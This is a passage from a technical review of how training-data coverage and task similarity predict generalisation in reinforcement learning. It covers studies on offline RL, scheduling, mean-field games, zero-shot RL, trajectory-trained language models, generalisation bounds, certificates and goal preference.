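| Share of the data on action A that comes from the first state | Estimates in the first state | Estimates in the second state | Correct choices |
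|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A 16, B 20 | A 20, B 30 | Second state only |
| 50% | A 22, B 20 | A 28, B 30 | Both |
| 55% | A 28, B 25 | A 35, B 30 | First state only |
| 70% | A 49, B 51 | A 61, B 30 | Neither |

In the last row, bootstrapping has spread the overestimate for A in the second state to the value of B in the first. Santos and colleagues found the optimal policy only when the share was between about 48% and 52%. All four datasets contain the same pairs, so their state-action coverage is identical if they are the same size. The example deliberately uses a value function too simple for its task. The networks in the six larger environments could represent the optimal values, so this conflict does not explain their failures.

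### Random schedules and new problems

The scheduling study by van Remmerden and colleagues tests transfer more directly, because its test problems are new. In a flexible job shop, each job is a fixed sequence of operations. The scheduler assigns each operation to a suitable machine and tries to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The researchers trained on 500 generated problems and tested on others, including standard benchmarks. No action can change how long an operation takes, so the test problems are unreachable from the training problems. Coverage here is the variety of schedules in the data for the training problems.

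The researchers' own algorithm, CDQAC, combines CQL's penalty with a network that predicts a distribution of returns. They compared it with several other algorithms, including behavioural cloning and IQL, which learns without using estimated values of unrecorded actions. The gaps in the table show how much longer the resulting schedules took than the best known ones.

| Source of the data | Schedules per problem | Coverage | Quality | CDQAC gap | IQL gap | Cloning gap |
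|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple priority rules | 16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.34% | 19.93% | 29.13% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.06% | 20.66% | 13.91% |
| Both of these | 216 | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.31% | 19.24% | 22.37% |
| Random choices | 100 | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.68% | 21.34% | 21.85% |

CDQAC did best with random schedules, which had the highest coverage. Across these datasets and some variants of the first, its gap had a rank correlation of −0.946 with coverage (p = 0.0006) and 0.157 with quality (p = 0.711). A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and −1 would mean that more coverage always gave a smaller gap. The p-values are roughly what eight datasets would give, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. Some of the other algorithms also did best with random schedules, including a version of Offline-LD, an earlier offline method for scheduling.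 But IQL did worst with them, and cloning did best with schedules from the genetic algorithm.

The coverage figures also reflect the amount of data. The reference dataset has 16 schedules per problem and the random one has 100, although the original definition requires the datasets to be the same size. All schedules for a problem have the same number of steps, so the random dataset is 6.25 times as large, but it has only about 1.2 times as many distinct pairs per schedule. Size doesn't explain everything, because the genetic algorithm produced twice as many schedules as random choice but much less variety.

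Average quality is also a crude measure. The priority rules and random choice both scored 0.58, but the best schedules from the rules had a gap of 14.13%, compared with 28.16% for random choice.

Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the success of random data to two features of scheduling. Every step has a reward that shows exactly how much it delayed the finish, and even a bad schedule runs to the end. They tested this on the smallest training problems by removing these features one at a time. Without changes, random data gave a gap of 11.61% and the other sources 11.92% to 11.94%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Random data then gave the largest gap under all three changes:

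- Cutting schedules off with a 10% chance at each step raised its gap to 39.11%, compared with 27.41% for the priority rules.
- Replacing every negative reward with −1 raised it to 20.48%, compared with 17.6% for the genetic algorithm.
- Giving the reward only at the end raised it to 13.74%, compared with 12.87% for the genetic algorithm.

The first change also alters coverage. A problem of this size has about 50 operations, so fewer than 1% of the recorded schedules would reach the last operation. The other two changes reverse the ranking of the datasets without altering the recorded states and actions. Coverage therefore predicted CDQAC's results only when the rewards were informative.

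### Crowds in a four-room grid

*Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Brunnbauer, Lemmel and colleagues, 2024) compares coverage and quality for large populations of identical agents. In a mean-field game, each agent's reward depends on how the whole population is spread over the states. In this study, agents cross a grid of four rooms to reach a target and lose reward in crowded places. The researchers measured coverage as the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset divided by the number of all possible pairs, so their figures do not depend on a reference dataset.

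One study drew 100 datasets, each with 1,000 to 100,000 episodes, from expert, intermediate and random data, and trained one policy on each. It scored each policy by its exploitability, which is how much a single agent could gain by switching to the best possible policy while the others kept theirs. Coverage correlated strongly with performance. Data quality was a weaker predictor, except when the data came entirely from experts or entirely from random play. One reason quality was weaker is that an agent's return depends on what the others do, so a trajectory that did well in one crowd may do badly in another.

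Larger samples usually contain more distinct pairs, so part of the correlation may come from having more data. Coverage may also matter more in these games than it would for a single agent, because the algorithm uses the dataset to estimate where the crowd will be and cannot do so for places missing from the dataset.

The value of the same coverage also depended on the task. In a second task, the agents had to spread evenly over all four rooms. A policy trained on 100,000 random episodes failed, particularly in the lower-right room, which the data covered poorly. A policy trained on random data for the navigation task did reasonably well, although its target was also in the lower right. A count of distinct pairs would not distinguish these two cases. Brunnbauer and colleagues think the navigation reward helped because it reflects the agents' distance from the target at every step.

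### New rewards for the same robot

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) studies transfer to new rewards. The agent trains on recorded movements of a simulated robot, without rewards. It then receives a new task, given as rewards for up to 10,000 recorded states, and must act without further training. Strictly defined, a state includes everything that determines the reward, so a new task makes every test state new, but the robot's positions and speeds can still be familiar from training.

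The method, called forward-backward representations (FB), learns how much time the robot will spend in each future state. Write M(s, a, s⁺) for the discounted time spent in s⁺ after taking action a in state s. For any reward function r that depends only on the state reached, the Q-value is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s⁺) · r(s⁺),

where the sum runs over all future states. M depends on the policy as well, so FB learns a whole family of policies and picks one to suit the new reward. If the data lack a region that the new task rewards, the agent has no reliable estimate of how to get there.

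Jeen used data from ExORL, a collection that exploring agents recorded in the DeepMind Control Suite. RND, which seeks out unfamiliar states, produced the most diverse data. DIAYN, which learns a set of distinct skills, produced moderately diverse data, and random actions produced the least diverse. The scores summarise 17 tasks with four simulated bodies. VC-FB and MC-FB are versions of FB with penalties like CQL's.

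| Data | State diversity | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | High | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| DIAYN | Medium | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Random actions | Low | 111 | 131 | 133 |

All three methods scored about three times as high with the most diverse data as with the least diverse. The physical environment stayed the same and only the reward was new, so this is more direct evidence on transfer than most offline studies provide. But the comparison uses only three sources of data. Lacking a clear measure of data quality, Jeen also ranked the sources by how well another offline algorithm had done with them in a maze. That ranking is partly circular, because data that suit one algorithm will often suit another. Jeen considered the coverage and quality measures of Schweighofer and colleagues, but those describe data with respect to one task, and here the data might be used for any task.

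Random actions produced the least diverse data for these robots but the most diverse data for scheduling. A random scheduler always finishes its schedule, whereas a robot that moves its joints at random probably stays near its starting position. The diversity of random data depends on the environment, so the label "random" is a poor substitute for measuring coverage.

The amount of data changes how much the algorithm matters. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), the paper behind Jeen's chapter, average scores with 100,000 steps from each source were 99 for FB, 136 for MC-FB and 148 for VC-FB. As the researchers increased the RND data from 100,000 to 10 million steps, the advantage of the penalties shrank. They explain that a larger dataset is more likely to include the actions that the learned policy would choose.

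Another of Jeen's experiments shows the difference between covering states and covering actions. He took RND data from a maze and removed every movement to the left. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals. FB overestimated the value of the missing movements and reached neither goal, while VC-FB reached both. Only a count of state-action pairs would have revealed that the leftward movements were missing, and it would not have shown that VC-FB could succeed without them.

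### Language models trained on recorded trajectories

In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied the coverage of training data for language models. They used supervised training on recorded trajectories rather than reinforcement learning, so the models received no rewards. The test questions covered the rules of a task, such as which action was possible or what state an action would produce, and did not require the model to complete the task.

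The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on trajectories from 50 to 1,600 different sources, such as planning problems or computer programs. They kept the action types, trajectory lengths and number of training steps fixed. The test questions came from sources the model had not seen.

| Test | 50 sources | 1,600 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a possible action in an artificial world | 39.0% | 61.8% |
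| Predict the next state in an artificial world | 20.8% | 46.3% |
| Predict a program's output | 19.2% | 28.6% |
| Predict a program's output, given the order in which its lines ran | 18.0% | 37.0% |

Accuracy at listing all possible actions also rose in 12 of 13 planning domains, by up to 20.1 percentage points. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, it stayed near zero however many sources the researchers used.

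Coverage grew less than the number of sources. In the data for the first test, the number of sources rose 32-fold, while the number of distinct state-action pairs rose from 50 to 1,191 at the first step of a trajectory and from 35 to 291 at the fourth. Because the number of training steps was fixed, models trained on more sources also saw each source less often. In follow-up tests with larger models, each model trained on 4,800 examples, an average of 96 per source with 50 sources and three per source with 1,600. The higher scores could come from the new pairs, from less memorisation of the old ones, or from both.

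Widening the data by adding more types of action had the opposite effect. Long and colleagues asked models the same 200 questions about the results of five types of action. Models trained on only those five types answered 98.7% correctly. When training included 15 more types, accuracy fell to 47.7%, although the rules for the original five had not changed.

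## Measures of similarity used as forecasts

If only exact matches count as covered, moving one gate on a drone track by a centimetre makes the whole track new. A measure of how similar the test states are to states visited in training would be more useful, but only if it predicts what the agent will do.

### Similarity inside the network

Jiang and colleagues suggest that exploration can help in states the network represents alike, and one could turn this suggestion into a forecast. In Four Rooms, one could take the 512 numbers that the network computes for a test state and find the training state whose numbers are closest.

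This representation exists only after training, so it cannot help anyone choose the training tasks. It may also generalise poorly. Jiang and colleagues point out that the training objective concerns only the training tasks and does not explicitly encourage representations that generalise. The frozen-layer experiment in Four Rooms compared representations by their test scores, not by distances between states.

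A forecast based on the distance between representations can be wrong even when they match perfectly. Similar representations show that the network will act similarly in two states, even if it should act differently. In the Frozen T-Maze, an agent that ignores the signal would have much the same representation on the lower route whether it saw purple and walked there or saw green and slid there. The forecast would predict success in both cases, but after seeing green the agent goes to the wrong goal.

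### Distance to the nearest training task

Comparing tasks instead of states makes a forecast possible before training. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this kind. Write d(z, z′) for the distance between two tasks. They assume that

- every policy can run in every task, and all tasks share the same distribution of starting states
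- no policy's return changes by more than L × d(z, z′) between tasks z and z′
- the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible in every training task.

If r is the distance from the test task to the nearest training task, then

loss in the test task ≤ ε + 2Lr.

The proof has three steps. Moving the best test policy to the nearest training task changes its return by at most Lr. In that task, the trained policy does at most ε worse than the best test policy. Moving the trained policy to the test task also changes its return by at most Lr.

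It follows that the loss is at most ε in any test task that was also a training task. If every test task lies within a distance r of some training task, the loss is at most ε + 2Lr in all of them. Unlike the density-ratio bound, this one can be finite even if the agent saw none of the test states during training.

One distance that the researchers suggest is the largest value, over all states and actions, of

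(difference in reward) + γR_max/(1 − γ) × (difference in transition probabilities),

where R_max is the highest possible reward and the second difference runs from 0 to 1. With this distance, their proof allows L = 1/(1 − γ). Now move one doorway in Four Rooms. A forward step that used to succeed now hits a wall, so the difference in transition probabilities is 1. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the distance is at least 99 and the bound on the loss is at least 2 × 100 × 99 = 19,800, in a world where the return never exceeds 1. Moving all four doorways would give the same distance as moving one, provided the goal stays put. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption may fail when tasks differ by abrupt structural changes.

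### A proxy built from task descriptions

Since they cannot compute the distance directly, Hidaoui and colleagues replace it with one based on two hand-picked numbers per task. They rescale each number to run from 0 to 1 across all training and test tasks, and define

proxy coverage = 1 − (distance to the nearest training task).

Experiments tested the idea on teams of agents in four environments. The models learned from recorded data and received no label identifying the task.

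| Environment | What the agents do | Numbers that describe a task | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX | Fight an enemy team | Allies, enemies | 5 | 7 | 3.2 times |
| LBF | Collect food that may need several agents | Highest agent level, number of agents | 5 | 4 | 1.3 times |
| Connector | Join pairs of points without blocking each other | Density of agents, grid size | 10 | 11 | 2.9 times |
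| RWARE | Fetch shelves in a warehouse | Shelves, number of agents | 8 | 12 | 5.4 times |

The last column compares models trained on many tasks with models trained on one, averaged over three algorithms. Many of the tests are well outside the training range. For example, every RWARE test has 16 or 32 robots, while the training tasks have at most eight.

SMAX shows how the proxy works. The training battles are 3 against 3, 6 against 6, 5 against 6, 10 against 10 and 7 against 8. If a model trained only on the first, the average proxy coverage of the seven test battles would be 0.24. With all five it is 0.83. The worst-covered test is 13 against 15, with a coverage of 0.49. (These values are calculated from the list of battles and do not appear in the paper.)

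As the researchers added training tasks, both proxy coverage and test performance generally rose. This is weak evidence for the proxy. Adding a task can never increase the distance to the nearest training task, so proxy coverage would rise or stay level even if the added tasks did not improve test performance.

Comparing environments is more informative, and it shows a poor match between growth in proxy coverage and gains in performance. Proxy coverage rose most steeply in SMAX and LBF, but LBF had the smallest performance gain. In Connector, proxy coverage levelled off early, yet test scores nearly tripled. RWARE had the largest performance gain, but its coverage curve was not among the steepest. Each plotted curve is divided by its value with one training task, so a steep curve may partly reflect a low starting point.

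The proxy also does not depend on the algorithm. In LBF, a version of CQL performed worse as the number of tasks grew, although its proxy coverage was the same as that of the other algorithms. In RWARE, drawing each training batch from one random task, rather than equally from all tasks, lowered test scores by about 37%, even though the set of tasks did not change.

Another RWARE experiment better supports the idea that new tasks matter more than new data. Increasing the number of recorded runs per task from 122 to 610 raised training performance, but test performance levelled off. Hidaoui and colleagues did not correlate proxy coverage with test scores, or use the proxy to predict scores they had not yet seen.

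### Fewer, broader states

Two situations could also count as the same whenever the agent can safely treat them alike. In the children's game of hot and cold, for example, a player needs to know which direction is getting warmer, but not how far away the hidden object is. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) uses a version of this game on an infinite grid. The agent sees only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and is tested from much farther away.

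Their theory uses an abstraction, a function that sorts the agent's possible histories into a finite number of abstract states. Suppose an agent learns the best policy for the abstract version of the training task. Its loss in the test then satisfies

loss ≤ Σ (M + D) / (1 − γ),

where the sum has one term for the best test policy and one for the learned policy. M is the error from merging histories that differ in their rewards or transitions. D is the difference between the abstract training task and the abstract test task. Each has the form

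(average reward error) + (γ/2) × V_max × (average transition error),

where V_max is the highest possible value and the averages give more weight to situations that the policy often meets in the test. As with the density-ratio bound, computing them requires knowing the test visits.

The bound is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, V_max is 100. If M has an average transition error of 0.01 for both policies and there are no other errors, the bound is 99.

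A corollary concerns the number of abstract states, n. Mustakim and Lehnert assume that the agent learns accurate rewards and transitions for the abstract states it meets in T training steps and makes arbitrary predictions for the rest. They also assume that, before the experiment, every way of dividing visits among the abstract states is equally likely, in training and in the test. One term of the resulting bound is

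(n − 1) / (T + n − 1).

If one treats the T visits as independent draws, this is the probability that a given abstract state never occurs in training. It is also the expected share of test visits that fall on unseen abstract states, if the training and test distributions are independent. With 1,000 steps, it is about 1% for ten abstract states and 50% for 1,000. Using more abstract states reduces the merging error but leaves more of them unseen, so the total loss should first fall and then rise. The bound also contains a term for the difference between the abstract training and test tasks, which cannot be calculated from the number of states under this theory.

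### Testing the theory across problem sizes

In the hot-and-cold experiment, an abstract state consisted of the last few actions and signals. Mustakim and Lehnert built the policy from a table instead of training an agent by trial and error. They listed the short histories that could occur from the training starts and, for each one, recorded how often each action was best. The policy looked up its recent history in the table and acted at random if it found no match.

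Starting 50 steps from the goal, the policy did much worse with one or two steps of history than with four. It also did worse with more than four, because it more often met histories that were not in the table. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible entries by up to eight, since there are four actions and two signals. The table can have at most 4,096 entries with four steps of history and almost 17 million with eight.

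The far squares are reachable in the strict sense, because an agent that starts near the goal can walk away from it. But the outcome depended on whether the table contained the recent history, and that depended on how finely the abstraction divided histories.

In a second experiment, the training and test positions do not overlap. An agent on a line sees a sign at the start that points towards the goal, then nothing until it arrives. A policy that remembers only the sign works from any distance. One that uses its whole history soon acts at random, because the longer histories never occurred in training. Remembering only the sign fails, however, if training includes only one of the two signs and the test uses the other, so training must still cover the signs, though not the test positions.

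Both results fit the theory, but neither was a forecast. The corollary predicts that the curve has a minimum but not where it is, and the researchers found the best history length by looking at the test results. They also supplied the abstraction themselves and left learning one to future work.

Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that agents may generalise better with fewer abstract states than with larger models. This is compatible with the warehouse experiments, in which Hidaoui and colleagues improved test scores by enlarging the network from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters, because a large network can still sort its inputs into a few abstract states.

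### Checking a trained agent for progress

One can also watch what a trained agent does in new tasks instead of comparing the tasks themselves. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, study numbered series of tasks in which the start or the goal shifts by a fixed amount from one task to the next. For example, a car has to drive to a goal that moves one unit to the left in each new task, sometimes with an obstacle in the way.

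They train a neural network, called a certificate, on examples from the first few tasks. It gives each state a number that should

1. be zero or higher in safe states
2. fall by at least a minimum amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal
3. be lower at the start of each task than at the end of the previous one
4. be negative in unsafe states, such as a collision.

If a certificate meets these conditions on a set of example runs, all those runs reach their goals safely. Suppose the number starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step. It cannot go below zero before the goal, so the agent must arrive within 20 steps. This guarantee covers only the example runs, not new tasks.

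Subramanian and colleagues evaluate an agent by running it on later tasks in the series and counting the steps that violate a condition. They compared standard algorithms, such as PPO, with several designed to generalise. They used five training tasks and 15 new ones for the car, and four training tasks and six new ones for two robot arms. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks.

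Part of this relationship follows from the scoring rule. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so an agent that crashes at step 10 of 100 has a violation rate of at least 90%. An agent that crashes also fails the task. The researchers call the relationship strong, but in their main results they plot it without giving a correlation coefficient.

The certificate must also generalise, because it learns from the first tasks in the series and a violation in a later task could be its error instead of the agent's. An agent that reaches the goal by an unusual route may also have violations. In tasks without obstacles, the better algorithms had consistently low violation rates, which suggests that the certificate extrapolated well enough there.

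The method comes too late to serve as a forecast, because the runs used to count violations already show whether the agent reached the goal. It is more useful for finding the step at which an agent went wrong. One could test it as a forecast by counting violations in five of the car's new tasks and using the counts to predict success in the other ten.

### Predicting which goal an agent pursues

Coverage is a poor predictor of what an agent will try to do in an unfamiliar state. An agent trained to reach red crosses may navigate well in a new maze that contains a blue cross and a red diamond. Neither object occurred in training, so coverage can't be used to predict which one the agent will choose.

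Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 PPO agents in random eight-by-eight mazes, each for one or two stages of 3 million steps. In each stage the agent had to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, sometimes with a second object present as a distraction. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

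The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object, much as chess players are rated, using an agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Scores like these can forecast a trained agent's choices, but they require many observations of that agent in unfamiliar mazes.

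Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red objects. Agents trained in two stages still somewhat favoured objects with features of their first goal, even if the second goal did not share those features.

A second method needs no access to the agent it is predicting. It represents the agent by ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object with features φ has the value

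v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table that determines how strongly training on one feature affects the others. Faced with a single object of value v, the simulated agent goes for it with probability eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Each stage of simulated training adjusts w to make the agent reach its goal more often, and the next stage starts from the result. Brown and Young call this latent policy gradients.

If w starts at zero and training on a goal g runs to completion, another object x ends up with the value

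v(x) = (1/τ) × K(x, g) / K(g, g).

K(x, g) measures the similarity between x and g, based on S, and τ reflects how reliably the agents reach their goals. With the fitted numbers, after training on a red cross, a blue cross has a value of about 0.90 and a red diamond about 0.42. The model therefore predicts that the agent will prefer the blue cross.

The method has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young tested it in three ways on agents they had not used to fit those parameters. The loss below measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones.

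| Agents used for fitting | Agents predicted | Loss | Loss of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the training sequences | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| One training stage | Two training stages | 0.185 | 0.378 |
| No distracting object | Distracting object present | 0.154 | 0.366 |

A version that used only the last stage of training had a loss of 0.207 in the first test, so earlier goals help to predict behaviour. The order of the stages mattered much less, since a version without it had a loss of 0.155. The model also identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, but that figure comes from fitting the model to all the agents at once.

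The method can make forecasts for new agents but not for new kinds of object. All 276 pairs could appear in the fitting data, including those with shapes that no agent had trained on, and the method could not predict a value for an object whose colour is missing from the table S. It also requires a large collection of agents whose behaviour is already known. The evidence comes from one algorithm in one type of maze, with one random seed per agent.

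### The methods compared

| Method | Information needed | When available | What it predicts | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | The trained network and the test states | After training | Whether the agent will treat a state like a familiar one | Not tested as a forecast |
| Proxy coverage (Hidaoui and colleagues) | Descriptions of the training and test tasks | Before training | Whether adding tasks will raise test scores | Trends compared afterwards, with no held-out forecast |
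| Abstract states (Mustakim and Lehnert) | A suitable abstraction, and test visits to compute the bound | Partly before training | How the loss changes with the number of abstract states | Two toy worlds, with the best setting found from test results |
| Certificates (Subramanian and colleagues) | Examples from training tasks and runs in test tasks | After training, during the test | Which agents solve more new tasks | Several algorithms, but success measured on the same test tasks |
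| Object scores (Brown and Young) | Three quarters of an agent's choices | After training and some testing | The agent's other choices | 89.7% correct on held-out pairs |
| Latent policy gradients (Brown and Young) | The training goals, and the behaviour of other agents | Before training the new agent | Which object the agent will pursue | Loss 58% below a uniform guess on held-out training sequences |

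Only Brown and Young made forecasts for held-out cases, and they predicted which object an agent would choose rather than how well it would perform a set task. Proxy coverage comes closest to a forecast of performance that could be made before training. The experiments by Hidaoui and colleagues would allow a proper test of such forecasts, because each of their 34 test tasks has both a distance to the nearest training task and a score. One could fit score against distance in three environments, predict the scores in the fourth, and check whether the predictions are better than guessing the average score for every task.
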